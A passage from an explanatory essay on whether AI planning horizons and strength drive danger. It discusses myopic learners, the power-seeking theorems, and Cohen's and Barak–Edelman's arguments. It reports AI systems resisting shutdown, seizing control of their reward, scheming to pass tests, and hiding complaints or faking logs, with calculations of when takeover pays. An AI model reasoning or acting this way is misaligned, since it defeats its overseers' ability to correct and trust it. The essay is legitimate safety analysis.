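There is no such guarantee when options are worth more together than apart. Half a bridge is useless, so a greedy planner with money for two projects will buy two park benches instead of the two halves of a bridge, however valuable the whole bridge would be. The citrate trait had this structure between generations 10,000 and 20,000, when the first mutation reduced fitness and only further mutations could have offset the loss. Any investment that brings a loss now and a gain later has the same structure, unless a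 value function counts the later gain when the investment is made.

Random steps sometimes get a greedy system past such an obstacle. If the walker steps in a random direction 10% of the time, it needs four random steps in a row in the right direction to clear the wall, which happens about once in 1.3 million attempts. Making the wall one square longer at each end reduces the chance by a factor of 40.

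### Selection among short-sighted learners

A developer can also put a selection process around a learning algorithm. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this makes supposedly myopic learners act for the sake of later rewards. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by driving away readers who are hard to predict, rather than by modeling its readers better.

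In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With γ = 0, the agent should defect because only the current reward counts, and agents that Krueger and colleagues trained with a standard algorithm almost always did.

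They then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still had a γ of 0.

Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step, so the outer loop didn't need to add up rewards over a longer time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picks up a correlation. If an agent cooperates with probability p, and its policy changes slowly, it also cooperated on the previous step with a probability of about p. Its expected reward is then:

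p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

This rises with p. Cooperating lowers an agent's current reward, but agents that often cooperate earn higher rewards because they benefit from their own earlier moves. The standard algorithm compares actions, whereas population-based training compares whole agents.

Two control experiments support this explanation. In one, a different outer loop, which maximized total reward over the interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. In the other, Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because its estimates also don't separate what an action causes from what usually accompanies it. Setting γ to 0 is therefore not enough to make a learner myopic.

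Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the cooperation by rotating the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that the next agent got the benefit of each cooperative move. With small populations and short intervals, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

They also simulated a news recommender whose readers become more interested in the kind of article they see at the top, and use the service more if they like it. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made its readers change faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%. Rotating the recommenders didn't work well here. Because the simulated readers change no matter what the recommender does, the simulation shows that selection can increase this change, but not how large the effect is on a real news site.

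### Language-model calls that share a memory

A shared memory can connect many short calls to a language model into one long process. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent's decisions determine what goes into its memory, and the memory influences its later decisions. One bad entry can therefore affect many steps.

*Memorilla* (2026) shows that training the memory alone can help a model through a long task. The model, whose parameters stayed fixed, played text games of up to 50 turns. When given the full history of the game, it averaged a score of 0.186 over three attempts. A trained memory raised this to 0.242, while an untrained one lowered it to 0.153. The trained memory helped the model stop wandering between rooms it had already explored, though the model still tended to fail in the longest games.

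A memory can also outlast the agent that wrote it. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed parameters learned from feedback on their work by storing it, and the stored experience remained useful when a different model took over.

If developers keep the memories that lead to better results later, they select among memories much as population-based training selects among agents. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) uses one reward at the end to score a whole trajectory, so an early note can be credited for a much later success. This makes memory useful for long tasks, but it could also reward notes that make the agent's future tasks easier in ways nobody intended. We can't tell from higher task scores alone which has happened.

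### Can we read a system's horizon off its parts?

A system's planning horizon can be longer or shorter than those of its parts. Krueger and colleagues' agents each had a γ of 0, but with selection acting on them, the effect of a move on the next step's reward influenced what they learned to do. Conversely, a village can fish with no regard for next year even if every fisher plans decades ahead, because each takes as much as possible today, knowing that others will catch whatever is left.

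A short-sighted process can also produce far-sighted systems. Natural selection, for example, produced people who save for their grandchildren. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

A distant result does not prove that a system has a long planning horizon, which requires that distant consequences influence its choices. The advantage that citrate brought at generation 33,000 did not influence which mutations spread at generation 20,000, so evolution reached that advantage without aiming at it.

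An experimenter can test how far ahead a system looks by changing a late consequence and checking whether earlier choices change. The result depends on what the experimenter counts as part of the system. The walker by itself doesn't respond when someone moves the wall, but it does if somebody keeps its map up to date. Rotating the agents in the prisoner's dilemma was one such test. It kept the rules for immediate rewards but gave the later benefit of cooperating to another agent, and most of the cooperation disappeared.

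## Does a longer horizon give an agent more reason to gain power?

An agent that considers distant consequences has a use for anything that will help it later, almost regardless of its goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would therefore try to survive, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged. Bostrom stated the general claim in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence* thesis. He wrote that certain things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that most of the usual examples, such as survival, money and information, are forms of power.

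How long survival and power stay useful to an agent depends on its goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to survive, because it can't fetch the coffee if someone destroys it on the way. But as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, that reason lasts only until the robot has fetched the coffee. Agents with broader goals have such reasons for much longer.

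Discounting weakens these reasons. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and its operators will shut it down after the current step unless it pays to prevent this. The rewards it would lose are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, so:

value of staying in operation = γ ÷ (1−γ)

At γ = 0.99, the agent would give up as much as 99 steps' worth of reward to avoid the shutdown. At γ = 0.5 it would give up one step's worth, and at γ = 0 nothing.

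### A junction with three exits

Gaining power often means giving something up now to have more options later. Suppose an agent can go straight to one final state, or spend a step at a junction that gives no reward and then pick the best of three other final states. The agent stays in the final state it reaches and collects that state's reward at every step. We draw the four rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them before it starts.

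Let *a* be the reward in the direct state and M the best of the other three. The junction delays everything by one step, so it is the better choice if γM is greater than *a*. Since *a* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below γM is γM. The best of three such draws averages 3/4, which gives:

probability that the junction is better = 0.75γ

This approaches 75% as γ nears 1 and is 37.5% at γ = 0.5. The balance tips at γ = 2/3. With n exits instead of three, and k extra steps instead of one, the probability is γᵏ × n/(n+1). For a single extra step:

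| Exits from the junction | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 67.5% | 74% |
| 10 | 45% | 82% | 90% |
| No limit | 50% | 90% | 99% |

An agent is more likely to prefer the junction when the junction has more exits and when the agent is more patient. But with γ = 0.5, no number of exits will make it prefer the junction more than half the time, and if there is only one exit, no amount of patience will either.

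If reaching the junction takes ten extra steps, the break-even point is γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of about 25 steps. For 100 extra steps, it is an effective horizon of about 247. With three exits, the agent therefore needs a horizon about two and a half times as long as the delay. Danger along the way works like extra discounting. If the agent has a 10% chance of ending up with nothing when it tries to reach the junction, we multiply the probability by 0.9.

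### What the general theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved results of this kind for a large class of Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. An early version was titled *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, but farsightedness has a more complicated role in the theorems than that title suggests.

They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

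POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − reward at s]

The formula subtracts the reward in the current state because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an amount per step. In our example, the junction has a POWER of 3/4 and the direct final state has a POWER of 1/2, whatever γ is. An agent with γ = 0.5 therefore usually turns down the position with more POWER.

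The theorems cover every way of shuffling any reward function's values among the states, without assuming that rewards are spread evenly. One action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if at least as many of these shuffles favour it as favour the other.

One theorem holds for every γ, but only under two strict conditions. The possible futures after one action must include a copy of those after the other, with only the states renamed, and the agent must have no third way to reach the same states. The junction doesn't meet the first condition because the direct route is a step shorter, and renaming states can't change that. If we add a waiting state with no reward to the direct route, both routes take two steps and the theorem applies. The delay then cancels out, and in our example the junction is better 75% of the time at every γ above 0. A short horizon therefore makes this agent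 less likely to choose power only when power takes longer to reach.

A second theorem drops the condition about timing, but it covers only agents that maximize average reward, the limiting case of γ = 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the final state or repeating cycle it ends up in, and it tends to end up in the larger of two similar sets of these. Shutdown is usually a single final state. For most shuffles of the rewards, some other ending is better, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads at once to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real score.

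For γ slightly below 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. No single γ is high enough for every reward function. For example, if the direct state is worth 0.899 and the best alternative is worth 0.9, the junction is better only when γ exceeds 0.9988.

At the other extreme, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state's reward. The junction in our example gives no reward, so this agent never goes there. If we instead draw the junction's reward in the same way as the other four, the probability that the junction is the better choice is 1/2 + γ/4, which rises from 50% at γ = 0 to 75% as γ nears 1. So steep discounting alone makes the agent indifferent to power, and it avoids power only if gaining it also means giving up immediate reward.

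A longer horizon can also make gaining power less urgent. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, that is at most 1% of the range. A patient agent therefore loses little by delaying an advantage it can gain at any time. The incentive to gain power is strongest for choices the agent can't reverse, and shutdown is usually one of them.

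Moving to the state with more POWER isn't always optimal, either. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time, even as γ approaches 1. POWER averages how much an agent could gain across reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can outweigh the many for which the first action is not optimal.

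### Agents that don't optimize

These theorems are about optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with death, a cherry or an apple, and the agent values these at 10, 5 and 0, so it chooses death. The three values can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the agent prefers a fruit. In general, if every setting that leads to outcome set A has n counterparts of its own that lead to set B, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour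 A.

Some very simple agents meet the condition, such as one that picks among the three endings at random and so survives two times in three. An agent that always chooses death does not meet it, because no setting will change its choice. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the first move in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which offers five actions. For most reward functions, a greedy agent will choose one of the four actions other than "down".

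The greedy result only counts actions, so it doesn't show that myopic agents seek power. The four actions beat "down" because there are four of them, regardless of what they lead to. At our junction, a greedy agent chooses between two actions, and the three exits behind one of them don't affect its choice. The exits matter only if the agent looks ahead or if training has taught it which first moves lead to good endings.

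Turner and Tadepalli treat the ability to be redirected as a property of the training process and speculate that more capable training methods will have more of it. This is plausible because a method that can teach an agent to reach many different endings can also teach it the first moves those endings share. But they don't prove that real training methods meet the condition, and they note that a trained agent doesn't necessarily pursue the reward used to train it.

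### How much can power predict?

Tarsney drops the step-by-step rewards. His agents face a decision tree that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes, and they maximize expected utility. A position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider choice of *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utilities at random without favouring any outcome or ruling out any assignment of utilities.

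If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position extends the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept some risk to reach it. These results are close to common sense, and real choices rarely meet their conditions because gaining one option usually means losing another. For a choice like ours, between one final state and three different ones, Tarsney proves only that the agent is at least as likely to pick the larger set as the smaller one.

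His agents also don't discount. We can represent impatience by treating a late arrival as a separate, worse outcome. An agent in the powerful position then can't reach every outcome available from the other position, because it can't arrive early, so the stronger results don't apply.

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes nine outcomes equally and hates the tenth gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 0.92 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second. We can't predict which position an agent will choose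 without knowing which kind of agent it is.

The same difference can matter more than patience at the junction. Suppose each final state is worth 1 with a probability of 90% and otherwise 0. The direct state is the better choice 90% of the time at any γ below 1, because an agent that already has what it wants gains nothing by waiting. If the probability is only 10%, the junction is better 24% of the time and the direct state 10%, and otherwise all four final states are worthless. This holds at any γ above 0, so an agent that is hard to please may be more likely to choose power than the direct state, even if it discounts very steeply.

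Tarsney thinks the thesis that agents tend to seek power is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that could gain nearly all of it. An agent that can bring about any outcome with near certainty can satisfy almost any goal. He expects the thesis to be much less predictive in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest agent can't hope for that much power.

### From useful to catastrophic

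Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many agents will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, while the theorems mostly support the first and some limited versions of the second.

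Thorstad also objects to counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem that holds for every γ implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike. In the second case, we can also learn little about shutdown by counting states.

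This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. If we let the agent in our example choose among ten equally quick versions of the direct state, the direct route is best 77% of the time as γ approaches 1, even though we may have changed only how finely we describe the world. The theorems still help when the options differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as whether a machine is working or switched off, but we can't learn from the mathematics which differences those are.

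Another problem with the shuffles is that they may not reflect how agents get their values. On paper, an agent that helps an old woman across the street could have its values swapped so that it prefers to rob her. Thorstad argues that this doesn't make robbery likely, because upbringing and training don't produce values by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues partly agree, since designers try to specify good rewards, but they suspect that this is hard to do. The theorems can't settle the disagreement because they don't model training.

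An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), makes a similar complaint about a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent gives each region a weight and adds up its rewards without discounting until a final step. The agent strips resources from one region whenever it can gain more by using them elsewhere. If it values the humans' region at 1 per unit and another at 2, moving a unit gains 1 for every remaining step, so the later the final step, the more reward the agent can lose in making the transfer and still gain overall. Thorstad objects that the weights come from outside the model. Designers who gave the humans' region the highest weight would get an agent that moves resources into it.

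He also points out that today's language models can explain why disempowering people would be wrong. This is good evidence that capable systems will understand human values, but he acknowledges that a system can understand those values without acting on them. His papers show that the theorems don't establish that a catastrophe will happen, but they don't show that one is unlikely. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

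### When impatient agents seek power

An agent that discounts steeply will pass up most power that takes a long time to become useful. Suppose it can use a resource now or invest it for one step and get g times as much. With a discount factor of γ per step, it invests only when γ × g is greater than 1. At γ = 0.99, a return of just over 1% per step is enough. At γ = 0.9 the return must exceed about 11%, and at γ = 0.5 the resource must more than double.

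Even this agent has reason to gain power if doing so raises its reward quickly. A program that can copy itself onto three more machines in one step, and earns as much reward on each of them, gets four times its present reward from the next step on. At γ = 0.5, it would give up as much as three steps' worth of its present reward for those copies. An agent with γ = 0 can seek power too, if the same action brings both power and immediate reward. For example, if its reward is the amount of electricity it draws at this moment, it will take an action that immediately gives it a whole city's supply.

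The faster an agent can gain power, therefore, the more impatient it can be and still seek it. Suppose an agent that acts once a day needs a year to reach a junction with three exits. It needs an effective horizon of about 900 days before going to the junction becomes the better choice. If it learns to do the same work in ten days, a horizon of 25 days is enough.

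## Does danger come mainly from a long horizon or from strength?

An impatient agent may refrain from seeking power only because it can't get power quickly enough. Its restraint then depends on its strength as well as its horizon, and researchers disagree about which of the two makes AI dangerous. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case that the danger comes from a long horizon. They focus on *long-term planning agents*. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time.

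The main example given by lead author Michael Cohen and his co-authors is a reinforcement learning agent that plans over long periods far better than people do. If people can withhold its reward, the agent can get more reward by removing them from the process. On a podcast from the Center for AI Policy, Cohen added that once the agent controls its own reward, its main remaining incentive is to make any interruption less likely. The probability of interruption never reaches zero, so the agent can always use more energy to reduce it.

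A small calculation shows when such an agent would act. Suppose people give it a share r of the largest possible reward at each step. It could instead try to seize control of the reward, which takes d steps without any reward and succeeds with probability p. Success brings the full reward for the rest of its horizon of N steps, and failure brings nothing. Trying is better when p × (N − d) is greater than r × N, or:

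N > p × d ÷ (p − r), provided that p is greater than r

If people grant 80% of the maximum reward, the agent needs these horizons:

| Chance of success | Attempt takes 10 steps | Attempt takes 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 85% | more than 170 steps | more than 17 steps |
| 95% | more than 63 steps | more than 6.3 steps |
| 100% | more than 50 steps | more than 5 steps |

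A weak agent does better by cooperating however far ahead it looks, and so does a strong agent with a short horizon. Cohen and colleagues treat danger as requiring both strength and a long horizon, since they want to stop developers from building long-term planners only if those planners exceed a certain level of capability. Cohen also accepts that some long-term planners would be benign, but he objects that nobody knows how to make a powerful one that would decline the chance to escape control.

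The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about reward. An agent that also valued honesty for its own sake would count seizing control as a loss. Cohen's more careful version assumes that the agent doesn't rule out in advance that controlling the reward signal counts as success, and that it can easily test whether it does. He finds the first assumption much more plausible for reinforcement learners than for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted.

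### Why a long horizon makes danger harder to see

Cohen and colleagues also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable planner. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains why. An examiner who gives the agent a real opportunity to escape may lose control of it, and a fake one works only if the agent doesn't recognize it as a test. Cohen warned that such tricks could work for years, through hundreds of published papers, and then fail with the first agent that sees through them.

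This problem depends on the horizon more than most dangers do. An agent that cares about nothing after the test has no reason to behave well now so that it can misbehave later, though it may still cheat on the test itself. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes scheming as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, and treats goals that reach beyond the training episode as a condition for it.

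### Harm within an afternoon

A strong system with a slightly wrong target can do damage even if it plans no further than the end of the day. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) mention an AI that designs bridges and is rewarded based on tests that engineers run before construction. They acknowledge that it could over-optimize against those tests.

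Suppose one bridge design in a million exploits a gap in the tests and outscores every sound design, but would collapse in a strong wind. A program that picks the best of 1,000 random designs then chooses a bad bridge about 0.1% of the time. With a million designs it does so 63% of the time, and with ten million more than 99.99% of the time. The average score rises from 10.8 bits for 1,000 designs to about 24 bits for ten million. The extra 13 bits make a bad choice almost certain, though the program's horizon hasn't changed. Its calculations never include the collapse, which may happen years later.

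Barak and Edelman think that regularization, which penalizes extreme or overly complicated solutions, can probably deal with this. It should help when the bad designs look unusual. Engineers also have an advantage because the program isn't trying to keep the gap in the tests open, as a scheming AI would.

Optimization power can be a poor measure of how much damage a system will do. One reader objected to Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power by imagining an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin not land heads on its next flip. The coin would probably come up tails half the time anyway, so success scores about 1 bit. The AI would get the same score if it vaporized the coin and then built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, to power a search for any sign that the coin survived.

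The reader is right about the score, which depends on how improbable the target was, not on how much the AI changed to hit it. But the relative entropy over the whole trajectory would be very large, because a Dyson sphere had almost no chance of appearing by default. The AI is also very strong, although its goal requires very little strength.

The danger here comes from a long horizon as well as from strength, because the goal has no date. The next flip may never come, so the AI can always find something more to check. If the flip were due at noon tomorrow, the AI would have no use for solar collectors that take longer than a day to build, though it might still take anything it could get by noon.

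For the AI to build the Dyson sphere, it must also have no penalty for using resources. Once it is 99.9% sure of success, further effort can raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, so even a small penalty would make it stop long before the Dyson sphere.

### How much does long-range planning pay?

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI's greatest advantage will be in long-range planning. They expect AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering and hacking, where someone can judge a piece of work on its own merits, but nobody can confidently assess a strategy for a company or a country until it has run for years. They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI with long-term goals. But they argue that it would have to compete with people assisted by powerful short-term AI, and they doubt that it would have an overwhelming advantage.

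Their main reason is that the distant future is hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple one for the next few days, but further ahead the two are almost equally uninformative. They expect the same in business and politics, so they think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

Long horizons also make training harder. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent gets through 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time, so it would rarely learn from a reward that comes after them.

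They also cite cognitive tests from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while future doctors scored 1.2 above it. This is weak evidence that intelligence matters little for long-range decisions. Scores in the same data rise with firm size, from an average of 0.4 standard deviations above the mean for heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for heads of medium-sized firms.

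In the online discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the argument from unpredictability. She argued that a chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point if it keeps returning to the same limited range of states, as the weather does. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so an early advantage can last. Barak replied that simple rules best capture the predictable part of the future, because noise disrupts complicated rules more easily.

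Barak may be right about elaborate strategies, but a simple one could still be dangerous. An AI doesn't need to forecast the next decade to gather money and computing power whenever it can, and these would be useful in almost any future. It can also respond to events as they happen instead of predicting them. Unpredictability therefore limits how clever a long-range plan can be more than it limits what a persistent agent can achieve.

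Another commenter doubted that long-term AI would need an overwhelming advantage to spread. Almost everyone might choose to use it even if its advantage were only equivalent to having 50% more computing power.

Some of the essay's evidence is now out of date. In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but it has since become a standard part of training language models. The time horizons METR measures have also grown from minutes to many hours, though they are still far shorter than a strategy that takes years. METR's finding that recent models are weaker at tasks that need judgment also fits Barak and Edelman's view.

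### Can a strong system stay short-sighted?

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI trained only on short tasks will not reliably develop long-term goals unless those goals also help it with the short tasks. Because training rewards each task separately, they see no reason to worry that an AI programmer would write a faulty test for its own future work, accepting a low reward now to earn easy rewards later.

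This isn't guaranteed. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, agents with a discount factor of 0 often learned to cooperate once population-based training selected among them. What an AI programmer learns could likewise depend on how its developers select among different versions of it.

A critic in the discussion of the essay describes how developers could select for long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company judges an AI's code by what users report in the first hour. Training then rewards good code, but also code that hides complaints or fakes the logs. A month later the company discovers some of this tampering and trains the AI to avoid it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will later discover, which requires it to look at least a month ahead.

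Discarding systems caught tampering could have a similar effect. Suppose 95 of 100 systems tamper for short-term gain, while the other five have long-term goals and behave well for now. If each check catches four-fifths of the remaining tamperers, the share with long-term goals rises from 5% to 21% after one check, 57% after two and 87% after three. Honest systems would also pass these checks, so the real share depends on how many of them there are.

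The critic guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. Edelman replied that companies have good reason to deal with it, since an AI that fakes its results harms the company using it much as a dishonest worker does. He conceded that the critic's argument would be convincing if almost all the harm fell on other people. Another commenter expected the harm to fall that way, and predicted that companies would settle for whatever made the visible failures disappear.

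An AI could also acquire a long-term goal by chance during training. It would then have a reason to perform well so that training would leave the goal unchanged. The critic points out that a very wide range of long-term goals would lead an AI to perform well for this reason, while few short-term goals would. He gave a 25% chance that this would soon become a serious problem and resist simple fixes.

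Counting goals has the same weakness as counting states in the theorems about power, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Edelman called the scenario speculative but plausible, and replied that it would defeat his and Barak's conclusion only if it happened almost every time. The critic agreed that things would be much better if it happened only sometimes, but people might still be unable to tell which systems were affected.

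In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares goes further and treats strength at long tasks and goal-directed behaviour as almost the same thing. He says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This is close to Flint's definition of an optimizing system, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI has feelings. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

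Long tasks in the real world keep producing unexpected obstacles. To finish, a system has to keep returning to the same target after each one instead of drifting to a new goal. Soares adds that this target need not be the one its developers trained it to reach. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented birth control. If the developers then try to shut the system down, their attempt is another obstacle to reaching its target.

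*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports preliminary results that fit the first part of the argument. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This is only modest support, since more capable models tend to score higher on most tests.

The main gap in Soares's argument is that it doesn't establish how long the wanting lasts. A model can overcome every obstacle for 12 hours and have no further goal once the software passes its tests. It can also take its goal from its instructions and pursue a different one the next day. In the translation of Bun, for instance, Sumner's scripted loops kept giving the agents their next task. The argument is stronger for a task such as running a company for five years, because an AI whose goals ended each evening could do it only if people or other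 software renewed them every morning.

A later review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* describes other ways to avoid the danger. An AI could pursue a distant goal but care more about acting with integrity, as many people do. Its developers might also find a way to design its motivation so that betraying them never looks attractive, though the reviewer doubts this would be easy in practice.

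### Four combinations

If strength and horizon can vary separately, there are four kinds of system to consider:

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A thermostat, whose faults affect one greenhouse | A chatbot that aims to be running in 50 years but can't copy itself or influence anyone |
| Strong | A program that searches ten million bridge designs and finds the gap in the tests | A planner that maximizes reward for decades and can defeat its overseers |

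The chatbot is nearly harmless today, but it has a reason to gain strength and can wait to do so. If its developers gave the same goal to a much stronger successor, the result would be the planner in the last cell. Making the thermostat stronger would not give it a reason to seek more strength, although a more powerful heater with the same fault could burn the greenhouse down.

Cohen has proposed a strong system that is short-sighted by design. His agent would talk with a person in a sealed room and maximize only its reward during that conversation, which would end before the door opened. It could predict how its advice would affect the outside world, but those effects would not count toward its objective, so it would have no incentive to take over anything beyond the room. It could still give advice that impresses the listener and turns out badly, for the same reason that the bridge program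 picks a bad bridge.

A faster agent can do more within the same horizon. In the calculation with r, p and d, a tenfold increase in speed cuts the required horizon to a tenth, from 63 steps to 6.3 at a 95% chance of success. Greater speed also leaves people less time to respond. Suppose an agent needs two hours to take over the controls of a data centre, its horizon is one hour, and the operators take half an hour to react. The agent has no reason to start, and the operators would stop it if it did. If the agent becomes ten times faster, it needs 12 minutes. It would then benefit from the takeover within its horizon and complete it before the operators react, even though its goal and horizon are unchanged.

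### When a short horizon makes an agent gamble

A short horizon can also create a danger of its own. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that have to stop when they run out of some resource. In their example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied. A satisfied user adds 10 points to its budget, and the conversation ends if the budget falls to zero. The assistant has three options:

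| Option | Possible results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 |
| Give an extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But if the assistant has 10 points left and only one round to go, it can't lose more than that. To the assistant, the moderate answer is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the extreme answer 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. So it gives the extreme answer, and if that answer goes wrong, the user bears the rest of the loss. Making the penalty for a very dissatisfied user ten times larger wouldn't help, because the assistant would still lose only 10 points.

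With more than 50 points, the assistant would choose the moderate answer even in the last round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that it also stops gambling on the extreme answer when the horizon is long enough, with the change coming somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. When its budget is low, it then asks for more detail instead and builds up satisfaction slowly.

These results show that shortening an agent's horizon can make it more reckless when it is close to failure. They assume a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities, so they don't show how often real systems will gamble. The longer horizon makes the assistant careful because it would lose future rewards if the conversation ended. The same potential loss gives a far-sighted agent a reason to resist being shut down.

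## What do experiments and incidents show about horizon, strength and danger?

Real failures are harder to interpret than calculations about hypothetical agents, because a dangerous system usually differs from a harmless one in strength, horizon and speed at once. Two stock market accidents come closest to isolating the effect of speed, because the main programs involved followed simple rules and did not plan.

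### Two accidents with almost no horizon

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already lost more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from the official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. SEC slides show the Dow Jones index down 3.9% at 2:40 p.m. and 9.2% a few minutes later.

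The regulators traced the crash to an investor's program that was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It used no forecasts to do so.

High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading counted as volume, so it could make the selling program speed up. If each contract the program sells leads to more than 11 contracts of trading within a minute (1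 ÷ 0.09), the program sells more each minute than the last.

The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the report, as reprinted by Mother Jones (2010). By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

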